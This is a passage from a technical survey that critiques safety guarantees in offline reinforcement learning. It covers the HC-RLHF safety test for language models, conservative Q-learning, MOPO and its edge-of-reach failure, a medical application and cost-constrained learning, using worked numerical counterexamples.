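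Accidental errors can also inflate the importance weights. If an analyst underestimates the baseline's probability by 20% at each of 20 steps, the weight is too large by a factor of 1.25²⁰, or about 87. Such errors are likely in hospitals, where analysts have to estimate these probabilities.

### Safety tests for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies a Seldonian test to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, learns a separate cost model for harmfulness and requires the average cost to stay below a limit during training. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, adds a probability that the finished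 model meets the limit, which Safe RLHF does not give.

HC-RLHF divides the prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate on the first set under a stricter cost limit, so that the candidate is likely to pass the later test. It then uses the cost model to score the candidate's answers to the held-out prompts, and a t-test to compute an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is low enough, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Chittepu and colleagues tested this on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability.

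An important advantage of this setting over a hospital is that the candidate can answer the held-out prompts itself without harming anyone. The test therefore needs no importance weights and avoids their extreme values. The t-test is still approximate, as the paper says, but much less so here. An appendix shows how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead.

The test certifies the average output of a learned cost model over a particular distribution of prompts. If the cost model misses a kind of harm, the test will miss it too, however many prompts it uses. The guarantee doesn't cover users who write different prompts or deliberately search for prompts that produce harmful answers. Harmless answers can also offset harmful ones in the average. If harmless answers cost −1 and harmful ones cost 5, up to one answer in six can be harmful before the average rises above zero.

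The position of zero is a problem in itself. The cost model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the predicted probability that people call y more harmful than y′ is

σ( C(x,y) − C(x,y′) ),

where σ is the logistic function and x the prompt. Only the difference matters, so adding any constant to the costs, even a different one for each prompt, fits the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF has extra terms in its training objective that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. Its training objective therefore doesn't determine which cost separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and a limit of zero has a definite meaning only if someone calibrates the cost model against answers that people have judged individually.

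The rule about repeated tests also applies here. The strict limit during training makes a pass more likely, but only a single test on fresh prompts supports the stated δ. Developers who get "No Solution Found", change the training settings and retry on the same held-out prompts have to count every attempt.

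## Conservative Q-learning: a lower bound on average and the code that is run

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) builds caution into the learning by lowering the estimated values of actions that the log rarely contains, whereas high-confidence off-policy evaluation tests a policy after another program has proposed it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty to standard Q-learning and proves that the learned values then underestimate the policy's true value. The penalty takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The method handles images and robot control, and several public software libraries include it. However, the main proofs assume a table of exactly computed values and a penalty weight chosen to outweigh the sampling error, and the programs people run have neither.

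### A penalty for leaving the data

CQL trains a critic, which estimates action values, and usually also an actor, which is the policy. In each round the critic fits new action values Q to targets y, each of which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value, under the previous estimate, of continuing with the current policy π. CQL adds a term to the squared error and minimises

α ( E_π[Q] − E_b[Q] ) + ½ E_D[ (Q − y)² ].

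E_π is the average over recorded states with actions drawn from π, E_b is the average over the same states with the recorded actions, and E_D is the average over recorded transitions. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. If Q is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, the minimum is

Q(s,a) = ȳ(s,a) − α ( π(a|s)/π̂_b(a|s) − 1 ),

where ȳ is the mean target and π̂_b the observed frequency of each action. The penalty therefore lowers the value of actions that π takes more often than the data do, and raises the value of the others. Kumar and colleagues also analyse a simpler form without E_b, which subtracts απ/π̂_b and never raises anything.

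In an example with one state and one step, two actions each have a true reward of 1. The baseline chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the new policy with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and α is 0.1.

| | First action | Second action | Average under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simpler form | 0.975 | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| Form with E_b | 1.075 | 0.7 | 0.775 |

The simpler form gives a pointwise lower bound, which holds for every action. The form with E_b overvalues the first action, but its average is still below the true average and closer to it than the simpler form's. The practical version builds on the form with E_b, so the learned value of a single action is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. The guarantee also doesn't cover a user who trains a random policy and then always takes the action with the highest learned value. In this example, that action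 has a learned value of 1.075 and a true value of 1.

### How large the penalty has to be

Both theorems hold with probability at least 1−δ in the tabular case, if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. They also assume that the log contains every action in every recorded state. If an action is missing, the squared error does not constrain its value, and the penalty pushes that value towards minus infinity whenever π gives the action any probability. This is harmless in a small table, where the policy avoids the action. With continuous actions, however, almost every action is missing from every state, and the ratio in the formula is undefined.

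In the example, the penalty lowers the average by α times

χ² = Σ_a π(a) ( π(a)/π̂_b(a) − 1 ) = 2.25.

This is Pearson's chi-square divergence, a measure of how far the new policy departs from the data. Suppose noise puts the estimated reward of the second action at 1.5. The average would be 1.4 without a penalty, and with α = 0.1 it is 1.4 − 0.225 = 1.175. The bound fails because this is above the true value of 1. It holds only if α is at least 0.4/2.25, or about 0.18.

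The condition on α printed in the main text would not have ensured this. It uses the number of visits to each state, while the proof in the appendix uses the count of each state-action pair. Suppose the log has 100 decisions, 80 for the first action and 20 for the second, and the concentration inequality allows an error of 2.24/√N after N uses of an action, which is 0.5 for the second action. The main text then requires α to exceed 2.24/(√100 × 2.25), or 0.10, and the bound fails at that value. The appendix requires α to exceed 0.5/2.25, or 0.22, which is enough.

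Both versions divide by χ², which is zero when the new policy equals the baseline, so no finite α is enough in that case. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the gap between learned and true values then shrinks to zero, if approximation error is ignored. The learned value is then the ordinary estimate, which sampling error makes too high in roughly half of all logs. In the example, the baseline's learned value would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 at any α.

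The required α can also be so large that the lower bound becomes vacuous. One example has 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05, known rewards between −1 and 1, 100 samples of every state-action pair, and a χ² of 2.25 in every state. With Weissman's inequality, the error formula of Kumar and colleagues gives an error of 35 per step, so α has to be about 16. If the estimates are in fact accurate, the learned values are about 700 below the true ones, although no true value can be below −20.

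A count-based method such as SPIBB becomes less conservative about an action as its count grows. CQL's penalty depends only on proportions. At a fixed α, it is the same for an action used once in 20 times as for one used 50,000 times in a million. Kumar and colleagues say that α can shrink as data accumulate, and an appendix to their paper sketches a variant that divides the penalty by the count.

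### The safe-improvement theorem

The paper's last main theorem has the form of SPIBB's guarantee. It says that, with probability at least 1−δ, the policy that maximises CQL's penalised value falls short of π̂_b by at most

ζ = 2 ( C_r/(1−γ) + γR_max C_T/(1−γ)² ) E[ √( |A|(χ²(s)+1)/N(s) ) ] − [ Ĵ(π_D) − Ĵ(π̂_b) ].

C_r and C_T are constants from the concentration inequalities for rewards and transitions, and E is the average over the states that the new policy visits in the estimated model. For the same 50-state problem with 1,000 visits to every state, the first term is at least 445, while two policies can differ by at most 40. Even in the best case, where the new policy copies the behavior in the data, the first term falls to 40 only at about 124,000 visits per state.

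The theorem compares the new policy with the observed action frequencies π̂_b. A comparison with the policy that produced the log would need an extra term like the one Simão and colleagues derived for SPIBB.

The proof also has a gap because it does not account for the new policy and the baseline visiting different states. It has to bound the estimation error for both policies, and it does so by doubling the bound for the new policy, on the grounds that the expression under the square root is at least as large for the new policy in every state. Suppose the baseline sends half of 10,000 runs to one state and spreads the other half over 100 states, with two actions in each state, while the new policy always goes to the first state and copies the baseline there. The square root is then 0.02 for the new policy at this step and averages 0.11 for the baseline. The new policy has the larger error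 at the starting state, 0.020 against 0.014, but this does not make up for the difference. Writing out the two errors separately repairs the proof, but makes ζ larger whenever the baseline visits many rare states.

### How the programs set α

None of the settings in use come from these formulas. For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues fixed α at 0.5, 1 or 4, with larger values for smaller datasets, which at least matches the direction the theory predicts. For robot control, they adjusted α automatically during training, raising it when the penalty term exceeded a threshold τ and lowering it towards zero when the term was below τ. This improved results considerably. In one maze task, the success rate was 53%, compared with 21% for a fixed α of 5.

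But τ does not depend on the counts or on δ. In the noisy example, the penalty term in its practical form is only 0.87, so a τ of 5 or 10 would turn the penalty off and leave the average at 1.4. (The values in the benchmarks are much larger, so there the penalty does act. It also means that τ depends on the units of the reward.)

Kumar and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to τ. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the learned values fell to about minus a million. With τ = 10, the penalty failed to prevent overestimation in several of the tasks with human demonstrations, and values rose above a million. They chose τ = 5 for those tasks after looking at the predicted values. This needs no trial in the real environment, but a bound that holds because someone selected a setting where the predictions looked low does not have a failure probability of δ.

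The public programs differ further. The instructions for the original program, *Code for Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a hand-set penalty weight and a threshold of −1, which presumably turns off automatic adjustment. Among independent versions, CORL defaults to a weight of 10 and Ray to 5, both without automatic adjustment, while d3rlpy combines a weight of 5 with a threshold of 10. The amount of caution a user gets from "CQL" with default settings may therefore differ considerably between programs, and none of these defaults depends on the amount of data.

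### Softmax, samples and a slow actor

The theorem on the average value requires the penalty to use the same policy whose value it bounds. The practical version replaces E_π[Q] with log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), which avoids fully evaluating each new policy. This penalises the softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a) and may differ from the actor. Suppose the softmax policy is (0.9, 0.1) and the actor is still (0.2, 0.8), with the same baseline as before. At α = 0.1, the penalty then raises the actor's average value by about 0.04.

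Kumar and colleagues give a theorem for this situation that ignores sampling error. It requires the distance between the actor and the softmax policy to be at most the χ² of the softmax policy divided by that policy's largest probability ratio to the baseline. Here the limit is 0.0625/1.125, or 0.056, but the distance is 0.7. They describe the condition as requiring the policy to change slowly, and cite it as the reason for a low actor learning rate of 0.00003. But the condition limits how far the actor may be from the current critic's softmax policy, and a slower actor can fall further behind that policy. The learning rate is therefore best regarded as a setting that worked in practice. The instructions for their program use 0.0001, as does d3rlpy, although the paper reports bad results at that rate on the human demonstrations. Ray also has a setting that makes the actor imitate the data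 for the first 20,000 iterations, a phase the theorem does not cover.

With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral, which the program estimates from ten random actions and ten actions drawn from the actor. Taking the logarithm of this noisy estimate biases it low, so the program tends to understate the penalty. The samples can also miss a narrow peak in the critic. For a robot hand with 24 dimensions of movement, a region that covers half the range in each dimension is one part in 17 million of the action space, so ten random actions will almost never land in it. The actor's samples help only once the actor has moved there. Kumar and colleagues found the estimate too variable on the hand tasks, where a variant that penalises the previous policy instead often did better.

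### When actions share weights

In a table, the penalty can lower one action's value without affecting another's. A neural network computes all the values from shared weights, so changing one action's value also changes others. The paper's appendix extends the lower bound to linear functions and then to networks. According to the appendix, any α above zero is enough in the linear case if the function class contains the true values.

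A small calculation refutes this. Keep the two policies, but let the true rewards be 1 and 0.5, and let the critic have a single weight w, with a value of w for the first action and 0.5w for the second. At w = 1 the critic is exactly right, and the new policy is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Minimising CQL's objective without any noise gives

w = 1 + 0.3α/0.85,

because the baseline's average feature is 0.9 and the new policy's is 0.6. With α = 0.1, the weight is 1.035 and the learned value of the new policy is 0.621, which is above the truth. With α = 1 it is 0.81. The penalty tries to raise the first action and lower the second, but the first has more influence on the shared weight, so both go up. A larger α makes the error worse.

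The error in the proof is the claim that the projected penalty is never negative. Adding a constant feature repairs this step, because the penalty then cannot raise the policy's value on average over the recorded states, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The proof's induction over rounds still has a gap, because the next round's targets depend on values at particular states and not only on this average.

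The extension to networks assumes that each round takes one small gradient step and that the network behaves almost linearly, as very wide networks do. It also relies on a similar claim about the sign of the penalty, and adding a constant feature does not make that claim true. In the example, the gradient of the penalty is zero for the constant and −0.3α for w. A step of size η against this gradient raises w by 0.3ηα and the estimated value of the new policy by 0.18ηα. The argument in the appendix therefore does not establish that CQL underestimates with networks, and Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. The example does not show that CQL usually overestimates with real networks either, since their features are far richer.

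### What any theorem with function approximation has to assume

The one-weight example satisfies coverage, realizability and completeness, so its failure comes from the penalty alone. In larger problems, fitting action values is difficult even without a penalty. Each round's targets depend on the previous estimate, so a function class that contains the true values may still lack the functions needed to fit the intermediate targets. Completeness rules out this problem, but it is a strong assumption.

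Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no algorithm can remove the need for some such condition. They construct problems with S states and two actions in which the function class has only two members and contains the action values of every policy. Coverage is also good, since no policy reaches any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data. Yet any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) samples falls short of the best policy on some of these problems by a fixed fraction of the largest possible return. S^(1/3) is only 1,000 for a billion states, but it is vastly larger when each possible camera image is a state.

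The difficulty comes from too much coverage of the wrong kind. The data include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. One might object that a real log contains only states that somebody reached. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for data from actual policies, in which the required number of samples is at least a constant times

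min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) },

where C is the limit on the coverage ratio. This result is weaker when coverage is good. At C = 64, the smallest value it allows, the middle term is 4 and the theorem excludes almost nothing. At C = 640 the term is about a million.

These theorems are about finding a nearly optimal policy, which is not necessary for safety or for a valid lower bound. But a program that could compute valid and tight lower bounds for all policies from a modest amount of data could find a nearly optimal policy by comparing the bounds, and the theorems rule that out. A guarantee for CQL with networks would therefore need assumptions beyond coverage and realizability, or its bounds would sometimes be very loose.

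Other analyses state their extra conditions openly, so users can see what they are relying on, even though they may not be able to check those conditions on their own data. Che lists combinations that are known to suffice, such as completeness together with coverage of all policies. For linear functions, a 2024 result by Tkachuk and others shows that realizability for every policy and coverage of all policies are enough if the data consist of complete trajectories. This is compatible with the second theorem of Foster and colleagues, because their learner receives separate transitions without information about which one followed which. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) aims to avoid both completeness and coverage of all policies. Because of the impossibility results, its realizability condition has to apply to more than the value functions.

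### Measured values and what readers took as proven

The best evidence that CQL's predictions are conservative is experimental. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted with actual values on three datasets for a simulated one-legged robot. CQL's average predictions were too low by 43, 11 and 7. Those of the simpler form without E_b were too low by 151, 23 and 157, as expected from the theory. A rival method that keeps the policy close to the data gave predictions that were too high by 66, 1,399 and 4, and taking the lowest prediction of up to 20 separately trained critics gave errors from thousands to trillions. The penalty clearly helps, but three datasets for one robot are not enough to support a failure probability, and the same paper reports the runaway values at τ = 10.

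Caution can also hurt performance. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert data with random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew. This may be because χ² rises as the expert's action becomes rarer in the data. If a policy always takes the expert's action and that action makes up 25% of the choices logged in a state, χ² is 3. At 5% it is 19, even if the log contains thousands of examples.

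Kumar's slides, *neurips deeprl implementation talk*, list α beside network capacity as a parameter to tune. They also mention a deployed system for mobile notifications at LinkedIn. DI-engine's documentation describes CQL as learning functions whose expected value is "lower-bounded", but omits the conditions. Ray's documentation, *Conservative Q-Learning (CQL)*, says that the penalty "ensures that the critic does not output overly-optimistic Q-values". This is false for individual actions even in a table with perfect data, as the value of 1.075 shows.

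## MOPO: a guarantee that depends on an error estimate

Model-based offline policy optimisation (MOPO) penalises the reward, whereas CQL penalises the action values. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) first trains neural networks on the log to predict the next state and the reward. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the prediction seems unreliable, then trains a policy inside this model as if it were the real environment. The policy can therefore use states and actions that the log does not contain, if the model predicts them well. *MOPO* claims that its algorithm maximises a lower bound on the policy's true value. The claim holds if the penalty always covers the model's error, but the program computes the penalty from an estimate of that error, which may be too small. A later test with a perfect model, which has no error to cover, showed a second problem in how the program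 trains the policy.

### From one wrong transition to the whole return

The proof starts from an exact formula, the telescoping lemma. Let P̂ be the learned transition distribution and V the true value function of a policy π. At each state-action pair, the model misjudges the expected value of the next state by

G(s,a) = E_{s′∼P̂}[V(s′)] − E_{s′∼P}[V(s′)].

Now imagine following π for j steps in the model and then continuing in the real environment. For j = 0 the expected return is J(π), and as j grows it approaches Ĵ(π), the value in the model. Going from j to j + 1 replaces one real transition with a modelled one, which changes the expected return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G at that step. Adding up all the changes gives

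Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σ_{s,a} ρ̂(s,a) G(s,a),

where ρ̂ counts the discounted visits of π in the model.

The machine from the first section, whose estimated model has no breakdowns under fast running, provides a check on the formula. Under "always fast", the true value of a working machine is 3.57 and that of a broken one is 0, so the model overestimates the expected value of the next state by 0.2 × 3.57 = 0.714 at each fast step. In the model the machine runs forever, which amounts to ten discounted visits. The formula gives 0.9 × 10 × 0.714 = 6.43, which matches the gap between the estimated value of 10 and the true value of 3.57.

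Nobody knows V, but it cannot exceed R_max/(1−γ) in size, so |G(s,a)| is at most R_max/(1−γ) times the L1 distance between P̂ and P. Yu and colleagues now assume an error estimate u(s,a) that is at least as large as this distance at every state-action pair. With λ = γR_max/(1−γ), it follows that

J(π) ≥ Σ_{s,a} ρ̂(s,a) [ r(s,a) − λu(s,a) ].

The right-hand side is the value of π in the model with the penalised reward, written J̃(π). If π_D maximises J̃, then for every policy π, including the baseline,

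J(π_D) ≥ J̃(π_D) ≥ J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π),

where U(π) is the discounted sum of u along the path of π in the model. The first and last inequalities need u to cover the model's error. The second needs the program to have found the best policy in the penalised model.

The first inequality requires the penalty to cover the error only on average over the states that π_D visits in the model. But π_D is chosen for its high penalised value, so it will tend to go where u is too small. The assumption therefore has to cover every state-action pair.

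The theorem has no failure probability δ. For a table of counts, Weissman's inequality could supply a suitable u that holds with probability 1−δ. The theorem instead assumes a suitable u, and this assumption replaces the whole statistical part of the proof. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis relies on an "oracle" for u.

The L1 distance is also a poor measure of error for the tasks in the paper. The simulated robots are deterministic, so the true next state is a single point, while the networks predict a normal distribution, which gives any single point a probability of zero. The L1 distance is then 2, its maximum, however good the prediction is. With γ = 0.99, the penalties along any path add up to at least 19,800 R_max, although the values of two policies can differ by at most 200 R_max. The paper has another version of the bound that measures how far apart the predicted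 and true next states lie. This avoids the problem, but it requires a limit on how fast the policy's value changes between neighbouring states, which the authors say one generally cannot verify. (The paper also equates the distance in its proof with total variation, which is half the L1 distance, so with rewards of both signs its printed bound on G is too small by a factor of 2.)

### The penalty in the program

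In the program, Yu and colleagues train seven networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward. They set u to the largest standard deviation that any network predicts, and state that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". The predicted standard deviation measures how noisy the outcome seems to be, and training does not force it to exceed the prediction's error.

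In the machine example, the error estimate would rank the two actions the wrong way round. Suppose each member of the ensemble is a table of frequencies computed from a random resample of the log. No resample contains a breakdown of a fast machine, so every member predicts with certainty that fast machines keep working. The predicted standard deviation and the disagreement between members are both zero for fast running, so the penalised value of "always fast" stays at 10. Slow running has a predicted standard deviation of about 0.22 and is penalised, although its estimated breakdown rate of 5.3% is almost exactly right. Neural networks start from different random weights and usually disagree at least a little about rare actions, but their disagreement can be smaller than their error.

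The weight λ does not come from the theory either. Yu and colleagues treat it as a setting to raise if u underestimates the error and lower if u overestimates it. For most datasets they tried 1 and 5 for both λ and the length of simulated runs (rollouts), and reported the best final performance, which can only be measured in the real environment.

The short rollouts also depart from the theorem, which concerns the full return. At γ = 0.99, the first five steps account for only 5% of the total discount weight. The program uses a critic like CQL's to estimate the return from later steps, which account for the other 95%.

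MOPO's benchmark results are sometimes worse than the theorem suggests. According to Yu and colleagues, the learned policy should do at least as well as the baseline, because the model should be accurate on the baseline's path. They tested MOPO on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. On a log of the one-legged Hopper that mixes expert and mediocre runs, MOPO scored 23.7, while imitating the log scored 111.9. This is consistent with the theorem, since U may be large or the assumption false, but a user would have had no warning of the low score.

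### How well the penalties track the error

The assumption about u can be tested in a simulator, where the true next state is available. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with five others. They trained policies in models without a penalty, selected the five policies whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed their imagined trajectories in the simulator. This gave the true error of each prediction where a penalty matters most.

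The rank correlation between MOPO's penalty and the true error was 0.58 for the two-legged HalfCheetah and 0.73 for Hopper. The standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which combines predicted noise with disagreement between the networks, did slightly better at 0.61 and 0.79. Two other penalties had correlations near zero on HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detected the worst 1% of errors. MOPO's penalty ranked a bad prediction above an ordinary one 92% of the time, but its average precision was only 0.20, so roughly four in five of the predictions it flagged were not among the worst 1%.

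These figures are respectable for a heuristic, but a correlation cannot establish that the penalty bounds the error. A penalty equal to a tenth of the error at every state-action pair would correlate perfectly with the error and still be too small everywhere. A larger λ would fix this, but determining how much larger it must be requires knowing the true errors.

Lu and colleagues then searched for better settings with an automatic optimiser and raised the average score over 12 datasets from 34.2 to 65.2. On the Hopper log where MOPO had done so badly, the score rose from 24.9 in their own run of MOPO to 105.8, with λ = 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. The best λ varied widely. With the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, it was 4.5 for one Hopper dataset and 37 for another. The theoretical λ depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward, which are the same for both. The tuned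 λ is therefore compensating for errors in u that differ from one dataset to the next. (Three of the selected values lie below 1, although the paper gives the search range as 1 to 100.)

### Training with a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether model error was the only difficulty by replacing the learned model with the simulator and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. Rollouts still started from states in the log and stopped after a few steps. With a perfect model, the penalties in MOPO and its main relatives are all zero, so the methods become identical and one set of runs tests them all. With u = 0, the theorem implies that the learned policy should be the best possible one.

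The table gives average D4RL scores over six training runs. The first column of scores is for MOBILE, a successor to MOPO and the strongest method of this kind at the time.

| Robot and dataset | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
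| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

Training collapsed on five of the nine datasets. Sims and colleagues write in the abstract that existing methods "completely fail", which is too strong for HalfCheetah, where two scores hardly changed. The two entries of 72.2 also have the same standard deviation, so one may be a copying error. The paper does not explain why HalfCheetah is different. For its own method, it lists five-step rollouts for HalfCheetah and one-step rollouts for the Hopper and Walker2d datasets in the table. If the failed runs used the same lengths, that may partly explain the difference.

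In another experiment on one Walker2d dataset, they blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the predictions approached the truth, even though they retuned λ.

### Values that nobody corrects

The cause is the short rollouts. Suppose the log contains only state A, where the policy can either stop and collect a reward of 1 or go on to B without reward. B leads to C, and there is no reward from C on. The best policy stops in A.

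Two-step rollouts contain the transitions from A to B and from B to C. The program updates the value of B from the value of C, but it never updates the value of C, because every rollout ends there before taking an action. If the critic starts with a value of 5 for C, then with γ = 0.9 it learns 4.5 for B and 4.05 for going on from A. The policy therefore goes on from A, giving up a reward of 1 and receiving nothing. This happens even though the model is perfect, and more two-step rollouts will not help. With a third step, the rollouts would include the zero reward at C, and the value of C would fall to zero.

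Sims and colleagues call C an "edge-of-reach" state, meaning one that a policy can reach in the last step of a rollout but not before. (Their formal definition leaves out the starting states. Read literally, it would make every reachable state edge-of-reach when rollouts last one step.)

The error at C stays at 5 in a table, but in a network B and C share weights, so raising the value of B can raise the value of C, which then raises the target for B. If the critic always values C at 1.2 times B, each update multiplies both values by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and after 300 updates they have grown ten-billionfold. Sims and colleagues observed values above 10¹⁰ on Walker2d with a learned model and no penalty. Errors in the predicted rewards cannot explain these values, which would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step at γ = 0.99. The model's rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true ones.

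A smaller experiment tested the explanation directly. A policy moved a point around a plane with known dynamics, starting in a central square, and training used rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved at first, but then the policy began to move toward states where the critic's value estimates had never been corrected, and performance collapsed after about 160 rounds of training. When the researchers inserted the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task. This is strong evidence for the explanation in that environment.

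The collapse is consistent with the theorem of Yu and colleagues. The best policy in a perfect model is also the best policy in reality, but the program did not find it. The inequality that fails is J̃(π_D) ≥ J̃(π), which has nothing to do with the error estimate.

Sims and colleagues argue that MOPO worked with learned models because its penalty accidentally discouraged the policy from going to edge-of-reach states. They reason that model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states are both more common far from the logged data. The evidence for this is only moderate. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among critics, which tends to be high at edge-of-reach states, was between 0.27 and 0.49.

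### Repairing the critic or lengthening the rollouts

As a remedy, Sims and colleagues propose Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), which drops the penalty on the reward. It trains ten or more critics, adds a term that keeps them diverse, and uses their lowest prediction as the target. The critics disagree at states where they have had no training, so the lowest prediction there is low. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on the nine datasets, and with learned models it roughly matched the best existing methods. However, the researchers retuned the diversity term for the true dynamics, raising its weight by a factor of 10 to 200 on the three Walker2d datasets.

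RAVL has no safety guarantee, because the lowest of several predictions can still be far too high. The CQL experiments showed this for critics trained only on the log, without a diversity term. Sims and colleagues also acknowledge that D4RL's models are unusually accurate, and that elsewhere a method may have to handle both model errors and edge-of-reach states.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) accepts that edge-of-reach states are a separate problem from accumulating model error, but notes that RAVL still relies on short rollouts. It proposes running each rollout for as long as the model's uncertainty stays below a threshold. With γ = 0.99, discounting leaves 95% of an error in the critic's final value after a five-step rollout, but less than 1% after 500 steps.

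Long rollouts give model errors more time to build up, and *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the choice of length as a trade-off between the two kinds of error. How fast model errors build up is disputed. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) reports that these errors need not grow exponentially if the policy can react to the simulated state. Lu and colleagues' good results with rollouts of more than 40 steps also suggest this.

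### The same assumption at the bedside

Medical papers have adopted MOPO's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) repeats that, in theory, well-calibrated uncertainty and a properly tuned λ should lead only to safe improvements, but notes that in practice MOPO often fails to match expert data. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, by Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), develops a medical case in more detail. Some patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts pump too little blood, receive a small mechanical pump. Doctors lower its level step by step as the patients recover, but have no agreed schedule. Tumay, Sun and colleagues trained a policy for this from the records of 379 patients.

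Their algorithm, CORMPO, uses a different penalty. They point out that MOPO's estimate confuses noise in the outcome with lack of data, as it does for the machine. CORMPO instead estimates a density p(s,a), which is high where the log contains many similar states and actions, and sets

u(s,a) = τ − log p(s,a),

where τ is a threshold. Above the threshold, the penalty becomes a bonus.

Theorem 1 of the paper starts from the same telescoping lemma. It then assumes constants C and ε₀ such that, at every state-action pair,

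‖P̂(·|s,a) − P(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ C max(u(s,a), 0) + ε₀.

The true value is therefore at least the penalised value in the model, minus γR_max ε₀/(1−γ)² and minus a term for the bonuses. Tumay and colleagues call their assumptions mild. In an appendix, they argue that a network should be less accurate where it has seen less data, which is plausible. But they argue for an error that is linear in p, while the algorithm uses log p. They also do not estimate C or ε₀.

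The size of ε₀ matters because it has to cover the model's error wherever data are plentiful. The model omits the drugs and surgery that patients also received. If doctors lower the pump level mainly for patients who are recovering for other reasons, the model will overstate the benefit of the lower level. The same bias affected the AI Clinician, and denser data does not reduce it. The L1 distance is also a problem again, because the model gets its randomness from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so it can produce only a finite number of predictions for any state and action. If a real patient's next state varies continuously, the L1 distance is 2 everywhere and ε₀ has to be 2. The bound is then vacuous for any γ above 0.5.

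The paper does check the model's accuracy and the policy's performance inside the model. The model's predictions were more accurate on average than those of four alternatives, and its error grew slowly over six hours. The mean absolute error was 4.90 when the pump level stayed the same and 7.47 when it changed, so the model is least accurate about the decisions the policy has to make. In simulated six-hour episodes, CORMPO had an average physiological reward of 0.687, compared with 0.557 for the doctors' decisions and 0.530 for the best competing algorithm.

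These scores are values of Ĵ, whereas J measures how the policy would perform on real patients. According to the paper's pseudocode, the policy is trained and scored in the same model, so an error that the policy has learned to exploit also raises its score. The theorem is supposed to bound the gap between Ĵ and J, but no experiment in the paper measures that gap. Comparing the model's prediction errors on held-out patients with u(s,a) would show whether errors grow with the penalty where records exist, but not what effect a pump level would have if doctors never chose it for such patients.

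## Offline learning under cost limits: the certified mixture and the deployed policy

CQL and MOPO build caution into a single number, the policy's estimated value. Many users need to maximise a reward while keeping a separate cost, such as collisions or side effects, under a limit. The usual algorithms for this problem train a long sequence of policies, and their theorems apply to a random mixture of the whole sequence. Some programs deploy only the last policy, whose cost can be twice the limit even when the mixture's cost is exactly at the limit.

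### A price on cost

The task is to maximise J(π) while keeping the expected discounted cost C(π) at or below the limit c. The standard method puts a price λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − c).

Two players then take turns. One picks the policy with the highest L at the current λ, which is an ordinary offline learning problem with a modified reward. The other raises λ if that policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) applied this method to fixed datasets. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) developed O3SRL, a version that needs less computation.

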